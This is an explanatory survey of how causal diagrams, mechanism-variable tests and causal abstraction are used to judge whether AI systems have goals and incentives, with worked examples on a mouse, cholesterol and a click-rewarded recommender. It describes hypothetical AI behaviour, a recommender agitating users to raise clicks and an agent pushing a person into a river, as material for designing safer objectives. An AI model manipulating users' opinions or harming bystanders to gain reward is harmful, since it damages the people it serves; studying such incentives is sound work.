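# How the choice of variables and level of description changes verdicts about AI goals

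## Causal diagrams, incentives and the choice of variables

AI safety researchers often describe AI systems as having goals, much as people say that a recommender tries to keep users clicking or that a chess program wants to win. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues call this goal-directedness in *agency from a causal perspective*, meaning that a system behaves as though it were trying to steer the world towards a particular outcome. The description matters because a system with a goal, unlike one that merely happens to produce the outcome, should look for another way to reach it when the usual one is blocked.

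One way to make claims about AI goals precise is to draw a causal diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for features of a situation and whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. An analyst must first decide where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which values each variable can take. These choices make up the analyst's frame. Two analysts with different frames can study the same system and disagree about whether it has a goal. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake. When neither has, it is hard to say what it would mean for the system to "really" have the goal.

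An analyst can change a frame in three ways. The first is to move the boundary, for instance by counting a thermostat's designers as part of the thermostat. The second is to drop a variable from the model. The third is to merge variables and values into broader ones (coarse-graining) or split them into finer ones (refinement), as when a doctor stops recording total cholesterol and records its kinds separately. The theory of causal abstraction deals with when merging is harmless.

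### Causal models and influence diagrams

A causal model consists of variables and functions that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which all randomness comes from background factors outside the model. Once those factors are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

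An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other function unchanged. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the example of smoke and fire. Seeing smoke raises the probability that there is a fire, because the two go together, but filling a room with smoke from a smoke machine does not.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which each node is marked as a decision, utility or chance node. Utility nodes represent the agent's objectives. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides. A decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, called its policy, which maps what the agent can observe to what it does. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives higher expected utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system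 to report what it knows.

Most of this section needs only one small example, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). A mouse sits in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise. The diagram is a chain in which the choice D leads to the position X, which leads to the utility U.

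Let p be the probability that the mouse lands where it meant to, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that chooses right then gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. The difference between the two is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). An optimal mouse goes right when this product is positive and left when it is negative. If either p or q is exactly 0.5 the product is zero, and both moves are equally good.

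Watching the mouse go right does not reveal any of this, because a mouse that disliked cheese and believed it was usually on the left would also go right. Levine makes the strong general claim that nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

### Instrumental control incentives

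If the diagram is correct and the mouse is optimal, we can determine whether it has any reason to control its position by checking for what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. An optimal agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the effect of its decision on X alone would change its expected utility.

The word "alone" takes some work to make exact, since a decision usually affects many things at once. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, written $U_{X_d}$. First ask what value X would have taken if the agent had made some decision d. Then set X to that value by intervention, leave the agent's actual decision in place everywhere else, and see what utility results. Given the information $pa^D$ available at the decision, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

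$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

An earlier formulation, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), makes explicit that a single alternative decision d is enough. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

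The mouse's optimal choice is to go right, which gives it an expected utility of 0.7. If it chose right but was put in the position it would have reached by going left, its expected utility would fall to 0.3, since only its position affects whether it finds the cheese. Because the two values differ, the mouse has an instrumental control incentive on its position.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can affect the variable and something it values depends on that variable. In the same post, a gardener, Mr Jones, would gladly control the weather because it affects his grass, but he has no instrumental control incentive on it because his sprinkler doesn't affect the weather. Side effects are also excluded. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's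 car in the process. He affects the car as surely as he affects the insurance payment, but he has no instrumental control incentive on the car because nothing he values depends on it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Checking for such a path requires no numbers. In the mouse's diagram, the path runs from choice to position to cheese.

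A graph admits an incentive if some model with that graph has one, so a particular model may not. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so that q is 0.5, the path is still in the graph, but the mouse expects 0.5 wherever it ends up and the incentive disappears. Very slippery ice, with p at 0.5, has the same result. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, while a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible, and one has to look at the functions to know whether it is actual. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

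A missing path is only reassuring if the diagram is right, and data from ordinary operation may not show whether it is. Everitt and colleagues show two diagrams of one situation, one with an arrow from X to U and one without it. The diagrams give the same joint probabilities for all the variables under every policy, but they differ on whether there is an incentive on X. Similarly, if the ice is removed from the mouse example, the mouse's position always matches its choice. The records of any number of trials then fit a diagram in which the choice leads straight to the cheese and position leads nowhere. An analyst who used this diagram would simply be wrong, and one who disagreed with it would be right. To expose the error, someone has to intervene by letting the mouse choose, lifting it into the other square, and seeing whether it gets the cheese.

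An incentive is also different from an intention. Ward and colleagues define an agent's intentions by its reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain or lose through a variable. They prove that both require the same directed path, so an analyst cannot tell from the presence of that path alone which of the two is present, or whether either is.

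### Mechanism variables and the test for agency

So far, the analyst has simply labelled the choice a decision and the cheese a utility. Kenton and colleagues object that modellers often assume such labels without much justification, and they propose replacing the assumption with an experiment, based on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

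The formal version adds a second layer to the causal model. Each ordinary variable gets a mechanism variable, which represents how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slip probability, set by p, and the mechanism of the utility is the placement of the cheese, set by q.

Intervening on a mechanism is different from intervening on the variable it governs. Suppose the mouse goes through the same trial repeatedly, learning only from earlier trials. Lifting it into another square once, after it has finished learning, changes its position but gives it no chance to adapt. Changing the ice for every trial changes the mechanism, which the mouse can learn about. The test for agency needs lasting changes like this, which the agent can become aware of.

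The experimenter now varies one mechanism at a time, holding the rest fixed, and watches for a response, as Google DeepMind (2022) describes in its summary of the work. Moving the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the mouse switch from right to left. Restoring q and then changing the ice so that p falls from 0.75 to 0.25 makes it switch again. The decision rule responds to both mechanisms, so there is an arrow from each to the decision rule.

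The experiment so far doesn't show whether the mouse cares about its position itself or only about the cheese. To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues cut the links leading out of a variable and repeat the experiment. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means. The cheese has no outgoing links to cut, since the utility has no effects in the model, and the mouse keeps adapting to changes in q. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the response to q disappears too, which confirms that the mouse was adapting for the sake of what its choice brings about.

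An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is called terminal. The procedure marks a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, as a utility if one leaves it, and as chance otherwise. For the mouse, this recovers the original diagram, with the choice as the decision, the cheese as the utility and the position as chance.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram, but their proof requires strong conditions. Agents must respond optimally to every change of mechanism, and must break ties in a fixed order so that they never switch for no reason. Only decision rules may adapt in this goal-directed way, and each agent's decisions must be connected to utilities of its own. The experimenter must also be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. If the experimenter could instead vary p only between 0.6 and 0.9, the product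 (2p − 1)(2q − 1) would stay positive, the mouse would always go right, and its decision rule would appear as unresponsive as the rock. The range of values a mechanism variable can take is therefore part of the frame, and here it determines whether the mouse appears to adapt to the ice.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a similar criterion, treating agency as a matter of degree and withholding it from devices that cannot adapt when the effects of their actions change. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) objects that adaptation is itself relative. A fixed policy that gives different actions for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change. Kenton and colleagues can answer that they test for changes in the decision rule, but this settles in advance which variable has to change, so the verdict still depends on a frame.

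### The same system in other variables

Kenton and colleagues accept that the marks in a diagram have meaning only relative to the variables in it. For example, if the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese and keeps only choice and position, the mouse still reverses its choice when the ice changes, but position no longer has any onward links to cut. The procedure therefore marks position as the utility. An analyst using this model would conclude that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. Every experiment possible within the model would support that conclusion, and only an experiment involving the cheese would show that it is wrong.

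Their example is a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the workshop makes, and the thermometer gives a correct or incorrect reading. Three modellers of this process include different variables.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| Blueprint left out | Absent | Decision | Utility |
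| Correct reading left out | Decision | Utility | Absent |

The three modellers classify the thermometer as a mere means, a choice and a goal, respectively. Kenton and colleagues find each classification reasonable in its context. They explain that the first two modellers do not contradict each other, because each uses "the thermometer's mechanism" for a different thing and is right about that thing. When the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the rule by which a workshop turns blueprints into thermometers. When the blueprint is left out, the mechanism is the distribution of thermometers that get made, and the designer's planning is implicit in that distribution.

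Merging values can erase an incentive in much the same way. Suppose an analyst records only whether the mouse has left the middle square. It always does, so the variable never changes, and no decision affects it. The choice's influence on the cheese now needs its own arrow, which bypasses the new variable, and the path test correctly shows no incentive to control that variable. But it would be wrong to conclude that the mouse has no incentive to control where it goes, because it still has 0.7 to gain on one side and 0.3 on the other.

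Kenton et al. announced an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data in the abstract of their 2022 preprint. In the abstract of the published version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, they added the qualification "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

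## Cholesterol and heart disease: when a coarse variable can be trusted

Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but their experiments gave conflicting results. Raising it led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) traces the conflict to the choice of variable. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) lowers it, so a diet that raises the total can do harm or good depending on which of the two it raises.

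A toy formula makes the problem easy to see. Let

$$\text{total} = \text{LDL} + \text{HDL}, \qquad \text{risk} = \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}.$$

A patient with a total of 200 might have an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50, which gives a risk of 100. Another might have 100 of each, which gives a risk of 0. Depending on the split, the same total can give any risk from −200 to 200. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect on risk, and collecting more data on total cholesterol will not change that.

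Real risk is not a simple difference and cannot be negative. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that doctors also count a third kind, very low-density lipoprotein, in the total. But the logical difficulty is the same with three kinds as with two. Changing the total requires changing at least one kind, and an instruction to change the total doesn't specify which.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention like this ambiguous. They imagine a population in which each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and give the probability of heart disease for each combination. The last column of the table shows a variant of their example in which only total cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease.

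| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease | Probability in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the main version, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 0.48. Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could lower the probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8. If the drug in a randomised trial happened to raise HDL and lower LDL, the trial would give a probability of 0.1, and doctors could not tell from the results that another drug producing the same total could give 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be more honest to report the whole range, or to answer "can't tell".

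### Two routes that must agree

Rubenstein and colleagues ask when a fine model and a coarse model of the same system agree about the effects of interventions. Each model has a list of the interventions it covers, which need not include every possible one. Two maps connect the models.

The first map, τ, translates values. In the toy example, it adds a patient's LDL and HDL to get total cholesterol and leaves their risk unchanged. The second map, ω, translates interventions. The natural choice is to translate "set LDL to 150 and HDL to 50" as "set total cholesterol to 200".

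There are now two routes from an intervention i in the fine model to a prediction in the coarse one. An analyst can carry out i in the fine model and translate the resulting probabilities with τ. Or she can translate i with ω and carry out the translated intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if both routes give the same probabilities every time:

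$$\tau\big(P_{\text{fine}}^{\,\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every listed intervention } i.$$

Here "do" marks the probabilities that hold after an intervention.

Rubenstein and colleagues also place two conditions on ω. First, every intervention on the coarse list must be the translation of at least one intervention on the fine list, since otherwise the coarse model would make predictions about interventions nobody could perform. Second, ω must preserve the order of interventions, where one comes before another if the later one fixes everything the earlier one fixes, at the same values, and possibly more.

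The paper's example of what goes wrong without the order condition can be restated for cholesterol. Suppose every patient has an HDL of 50, and a disease depends only on the total of LDL and HDL. Setting LDL to 100 gives a total of 150. Setting LDL to 100 and HDL to 80 gives a total of 180. The two routes agree in both cases. But in the fine model, a doctor can get from the first treatment to the second by also setting HDL to 80, whereas in the coarse model she would have to undo "total at 150" before imposing "total at 180", so the treatments would wrongly appear to conflict.

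Total cholesterol fails the main requirement when the outcome is heart disease. If the analyst intervenes in the fine model first, setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 gives a total of 200 and a risk of 100, while setting both to 100 gives a total of 200 and a risk of 0. If she translates first, both interventions become "set the total to 200". The coarse model gives only one prediction for that, so no equation for risk can match both results. Making the prediction random doesn't help, because a model that predicts 0 or 100 with equal probability disagrees with the fine model in both cases.

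The icy-floor mouse from the previous section has the same problem if the analyst records only whether it has left the middle square. Putting the mouse on the left and putting it on the right both translate as "out of the middle", but the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.1 in one case and 0.9 in the other.

Total cholesterol would be a good variable for a different outcome. If the severity of some disease equaled LDL plus HDL, every way of reaching a total of 200 would give a severity of 200. Similarly, in the variant by Spirtes and Scheines, both ways of reaching a medium total give a probability of 0.3. Rubenstein and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, averaging a group of causes and averaging a group of effects gives an exact transformation if each cause makes the same total contribution to the effects and interventions always set a whole group at once. LDL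 and HDL contribute equally to the severity of the imagined disease, but they fail this condition for heart disease because they contribute +1 and −1 to the risk.

A variable that works for one outcome can fail when another is added. Spirtes and Scheines include a second disease that depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Even in their variant, setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect on this disease. So whether total cholesterol is a good variable depends on what it is supposed to affect.

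The same requirement applies to the test for agency that Kenton and colleagues propose, which assumes that an experimenter can intervene on any variable in the model. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, a post explaining the work of Rubenstein and colleagues, argues that this assumption hides much of the difficulty. In a trained neural network, someone has to decide which of its numbers to edit to change a high-level variable, and different edits may have different effects. The post concludes that the test's variables must form an exact transformation of the underlying computation.

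### Stricter grades of abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too weak because it can hold between unrelated models. Suppose a model of the weather and a model of a bank each have only one possible setting of their background factors, so each always ends up in the same state. Suppose also that the only "intervention" allowed in either model is to leave the system alone. Let τ map every state of the weather to the one state the bank ever reaches. Running the weather model and then applying τ gives the same state as running the bank model directly, so the bank model is an exact transformation of the weather model. The same construction works in reverse.

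The trick works because states with zero probability don't constrain the models. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which requires a match for every probability distribution over the fine model's background factors.

This still leaves the analyst free to choose ω, and some choices can hide a real disagreement. In the cholesterol example, she could translate "LDL 150 and HDL 50" as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 100", and "100 of each" as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 0". The two routes then agree, whatever the patients were like beforehand, but only because the translation itself sets the risk. They would agree even if total cholesterol had no effect on risk in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with two on-off variables. In one model the second variable copies the first, and in the other the variables are independent but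 the experimenter always sets them to the same value. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link.

Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ. A fine intervention sets some variables and leaves the rest free. It translates to a coarse intervention only if τ maps the fine states compatible with it onto exactly the coarse states compatible with the coarse intervention. Setting LDL and HDL leaves risk free, so it can translate to setting total cholesterol but not to setting risk, and the analyst's trick no longer works. They also require every coarse state to have a fine counterpart, which stops a supposedly coarse model from containing extra detail. They call the resulting relation a τ-abstraction.

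A strong abstraction must cover every intervention that the coarse variables allow. Beckers and Halpern illustrate how demanding this is with a 100 by 100 grid of black and white pixels. The coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and the black pixels in the left half. Because the halves overlap, the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500, so an experimenter can't set one without regard to the other. The coarse model is a τ-abstraction if the experimenter always sets both counts together, but it is not a strong abstraction.

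The strictest grade is constructive abstraction, a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable has its own separate group of fine variables and any leftover fine variables are ignored. Beckers and Halpern expect this grade to be the most useful in practice. They conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, such as when several concepts correspond to overlapping directions among the same units of a neural network. Whether these refute the conjecture depends on what the technical conditions are.

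The names of these grades are not entirely settled. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) compares the definitions and notes that later work sometimes requires τ to reach every coarse state even for an exact transformation, a requirement Rubenstein and colleagues did not impose.

### Measuring the error

Many useful coarse models would fail all these tests. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas, and a coarse model of how Pacific winds produce El Niño predicts sea temperatures only roughly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure how far apart the two routes end up instead of requiring them to agree perfectly.

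Let u be a setting of the background factors, and let $\tau_U$ translate it for the coarse model. Then the error is

$$\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i,\,u}\ \mathrm{distance}\Big(\tau\big(M_{\text{fine}}(u,i)\big),\ M_{\text{coarse}}\big(\tau_U(u),\omega(i)\big)\Big).$$

The analyst compares the two routes for every listed intervention and every background setting, and takes the largest disagreement. She may choose the translation of the background factors that makes this largest disagreement as small as possible. If the result is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α. If the error is 0, the coarse model is a τ-abstraction.

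The error depends heavily on which interventions are on the list. Suppose every listed treatment brings total cholesterol to 200 and leaves LDL between 100 and 150. Risk then lies between 0 and 100, so the best single prediction is 50, with an error of 50. If the treatments all leave LDL between 120 and 130, the best prediction is still 50, but the error is only 10. If the list includes every possible split, the best prediction is 0 and the error is 200.

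Judging a coarse model by its worst case may be too pessimistic. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average would come out right. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that weights each way of carrying out a coarse intervention by its probability. Suppose that 90% of the treatments that bring total cholesterol to 200 leave LDL at 150 and the other 10% leave it at 100. A coarse model that predicts a risk of 100 then has an average error of only 10, although it is wrong by 100 for every patient on one of the rarer treatments.

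The analyst must also choose how to measure distance. If she gives a variable no weight, mistakes about it don't count, so two researchers with different interests can calculate different errors for the same pair of models.

### Lumping together values with different effects

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) start from the "abstract invariance condition", which forbids merging two values that have different downstream effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition, and they argue that any method that compresses data is likely to violate it too. They keep the coarse variable but change what it means to set its value.

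In their main example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Company A sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers, plan 2 to 10% and plan 3 to 50%. Company B sells plan 1 to 10%, plan 2 to 40% and plan 3 to 50%. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. An analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive.

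Xia and Bareinboim interpret "choose a cheap plan" as a random draw between plans 1 and 2, in the proportions in which the company sells them. The probability of approval is then

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

at company A, and 0.26 at company B. In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company still makes a difference after someone has fixed the plan as cheap, so the diagram needs a new arrow from company to approval. The mouse's diagram needed a similar arrow once the analyst merged the left and right squares.

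To test whether the extra arrow matters, Xia and Bareinboim used coloured images of handwritten digits, in which the digit affects the image and the image determines a colour label. They reduced each image to "light" or "dark" and trained neural networks to estimate the effect of the shade on the label for a given digit. A network restricted to the original diagram never learned the right answer, however much data it was trained on. A network that used the diagram with the extra arrow improved with more data and had a lower error than a network trained on the full images.

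They also prove that their method always yields a coarse model that agrees with the fine one on every question the coarse model can express. But the agreement depends on how they weight the fine interventions that a coarse one covers, and they acknowledge that other weightings are possible. For example, a customer of company A whose broker always picks plan 2 has a 0.1 chance of approval, not 0.74.

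### What agreement guarantees

A coarse model that passes the test for exact transformation gives the same results as the fine model for the listed interventions, but it may still be wrong about the world if the fine model is wrong. LDL is a coarse variable that covers many arrangements of molecules. Researchers trust it because those arrangements seem to have the same effect on heart disease.

Someone also has to decide which real actions count as the listed interventions. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) use a dialogue to show how this can go wrong. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar forces B to 5 and finds that A has changed, and Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. If she accepts only the experiments that fit her prediction, no experiment can prove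 her wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every model that fits the observational data counts as correct about interventions. A researcher who believes that total cholesterol is harmful could similarly dismiss every diet that raises it but prevents heart disease, by saying that the diet did something else too. To avoid this, she has to decide which diets count before she sees the results.

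Even when the fine model is right and everyone agrees on what counts, the coarse model is guaranteed to be exact only for the listed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their own examples of exact transformations would no longer be exact if the lists of interventions were longer. Suppose every patient at one clinic has an HDL of 50 and the only drug changes LDL. A total of 200 then always means an LDL of 150, and the coarse model "risk equals total minus 100" is exact. At another clinic, every patient has an LDL of 100 and the only drug changes HDL, so the exact model is "risk equals 200 minus total". Doctors at the first clinic conclude that raising total cholesterol is dangerous, while doctors at the second conclude that it is protective. Both groups are right about their own drug, but neither can use their model to predict the effect of the other clinic's drug.

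## A recommender system that may change its users' opinions

A recommender chooses which posts to show a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to learn what the user likes, but not to show polarising posts that make the user easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues use this case to show how a causal influence diagram can expose an unwanted incentive, and how a different objective might remove it.

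In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, the user starts with some original opinions. The recommender sees only a model of those opinions and uses it to choose posts. The posts act on the original opinions to produce influenced opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Because this path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. An optimal recommender may therefore gain from its posts' effect on opinions, apart from any other effect the posts have. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions may raise the click rate.

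Suppose the recommender can show a political feed, which leaves users agitated, or an apolitical feed, which leaves them calm.

| Feed | State it leaves users in | Click rate of calm users | Click rate of agitated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Agitated | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Apolitical | Calm | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The political feed gets a click rate of 0.6 and the apolitical feed gets 0.4, so an optimal recommender shows the political feed. If the political feed left users as calm as the apolitical feed does, its click rate would be only 0.3. Because this differs from 0.6, the recommender has an incentive to influence users' opinions.

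Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Predicted clicks depend on the posts and the model, but not on how the posts change the user. The influenced opinions therefore have no outgoing arrow, and the path through them is gone. If the model describes the original, calm user, predicted clicks are 0.3 for the political feed and 0.4 for the apolitical one, so the recommender shows the apolitical feed. Changing the user's opinions would not affect its reward, but it still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks by showing posts the user likes.

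### Two user models behind one graph

Kenton and colleagues object that the verdict depends on where the user model came from. Suppose engineers fitted it to the click rates of earlier users. Those who saw the political feed were agitated when they clicked, so the model predicts 0.6 for that feed and 0.4 for the other. The recommender goes back to showing the political feed, but the graph still has no path through the current user's opinions.

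But the recommender's policy now depends on how feeds change opinions. If political posts had never agitated anyone, the records would show a click rate of 0.3 for the political feed, and the recommender would have chosen the apolitical one. Mechanism variables stand for the rules behind the ordinary variables. Here, the rule for influenced opinions affects the rule for predicted clicks, which affects the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as a sign of goal-directed influence, so they conclude that the recommender may be influencing users in this way, although the graph appears to rule it out.

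Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effects of earlier posts, and suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Kenton and colleagues accept that the 2021 proposal was probably meant to use a model of this sort, but object that the graph doesn't show which sort the designers used.

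The troublesome kind of algorithm is probably common. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that matrix factorisation and contextual bandits, two well-known approaches to recommendation, assume that users' preferences never change. Such an algorithm cannot represent a user who has been agitated by the posts it showed, so it will treat that user's extra clicks as evidence of a lasting taste for politics.

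Adding the past back into the diagram clarifies the dispute. Past posts affected past opinions, which affected past clicks. Those clicks shaped the user model, which determines today's predicted clicks. Today's posts cannot change any of those past variables, so the recommender gains nothing today by changing the current user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues' graph is right about that. But past and present users react to posts in the same way, and if people reacted differently, the records, the model and finally the policy would change. The recommender therefore selects posts partly because they agitate people, even though it gains nothing by agitating the current user. Both facts should matter to a designer who is worried about manipulation.

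Kenton and colleagues work through a similar step for a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an option and learns from the reward. They begin with two rounds, drop the first round's choice and reward, and then merge the matching mechanisms of the two rounds. This leaves an arrow from the mechanism of the reward to the algorithm's policy, which summarises the learning that took place in the first round.

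If the platform also refits the user model every night and the recommender's objective includes tomorrow's predicted clicks, the original incentive returns. Today's posts change today's opinions, which change today's clicks, which change the model that sets tomorrow's reward. A diagram that covers both days contains this path.

To fix this, Kenton and colleagues propose trusting the graph only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. The model fitted to past feeds fails this condition because the rule for predicted clicks depends on the rule for influenced opinions. A model trained on posts that users saw one at a time could meet it. The condition is not unusual, since Kenton and colleagues note that researchers often assume independent mechanisms anyway. But it will tend to fail when designers train part of the objective on data from the process they want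 the agent not to influence. Checking the condition also requires knowing the training history, which the graph does not contain.

The condition also matters for more recent work. *MONA* (2025) uses the same path test to analyse a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an approval score. It proves that an agent trained this way has control incentives on the current state, reward and approval but none on later states and rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learner has incentives on all the later ones. But if an overseer learned what to approve by watching how earlier actions turned out, the rule for approval would depend on the rules for later states, and the agent's policy could adapt to those later effects through the overseer's judgement. The path test would not reveal this adaptation, which may be exactly what the designers want.

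### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) interpret the 2021 proposal as a frozen preference model. The designers model a user's preferences, freeze the model, and reward the agent as though the preferences never changed. Under this interpretation, the proposal is a special case of a more general method.

The method is meant for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are an example. The agent is supposed to maximise the effect of its action on its reward, excluding any effect that passes through the delicate part. Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate variable. The agent then maximises the expected value of

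$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the utility it would get if it took action a while Z had the value it would have had under ā. If the default is the apolitical feed, Z is always "calm". The political feed scores 0.3 and the apolitical feed scores 0.4, so the agent chooses the apolitical one.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the value of Z. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule for how opinions normally evolve, or fix opinions at their starting value, as in the frozen preference model. In every case, the value must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive will return. This interpretation also excludes the model fitted to past feeds, because the click rate of agitated users is not evidence of how often calm users would click.

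An agent with a path-specific objective can respond to a person's position without using that position as a means to its reward. In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

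Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown, and those who clicked became more likely to return. All three versions of the objective slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but they did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

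So a recommender can change users' opinions even if it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In their example, a user finds radicalising content the most interesting, and a recommender that only catered to the user's existing interests would radicalise them as a side effect.

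Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls the tendency to change a variable, whether on purpose or as a side effect, an impact incentive. One way to reduce it is to penalise the recommender when opinions move away from a baseline. But the penalty makes the recommender's objective depend on opinions, which creates an instrumental control incentive to keep them near the baseline. Whether a control incentive on opinions is a concern therefore depends on how the recommender would use that control.

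Carey also redraws the repaired recommender, replacing the separately trained user model with "inert posts" that would leave preferences unchanged, the opinions the user would have after seeing them, and the clicks that would follow from those opinions. These variables make explicit what the earlier diagram left to interpretation. However, the hypothetical clicks never happen, so no one can observe them directly. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues, who infer them from gradual shifts in user behaviour, given some further assumptions.

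### When the records fit two diagrams

The feed example shows why assumptions like these are necessary. Everyone who saw the political feed was agitated, so the records contain no calm readers of political posts. The agitated readers' click rate of 0.6 could be due to their agitation, or they might like political posts and click just as often when calm. The records fit both explanations, but the recommender has an incentive on opinions only under the first.

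Carey supplies equations for Everitt and colleagues' pair of diagrams, mentioned earlier, which give the same probabilities under every policy but disagree about an incentive on X. A decision D is either 0 or 1, and a variable X always equals D. The two candidate models are

$$U = X + D \qquad \text{and} \qquad U = 2D.$$

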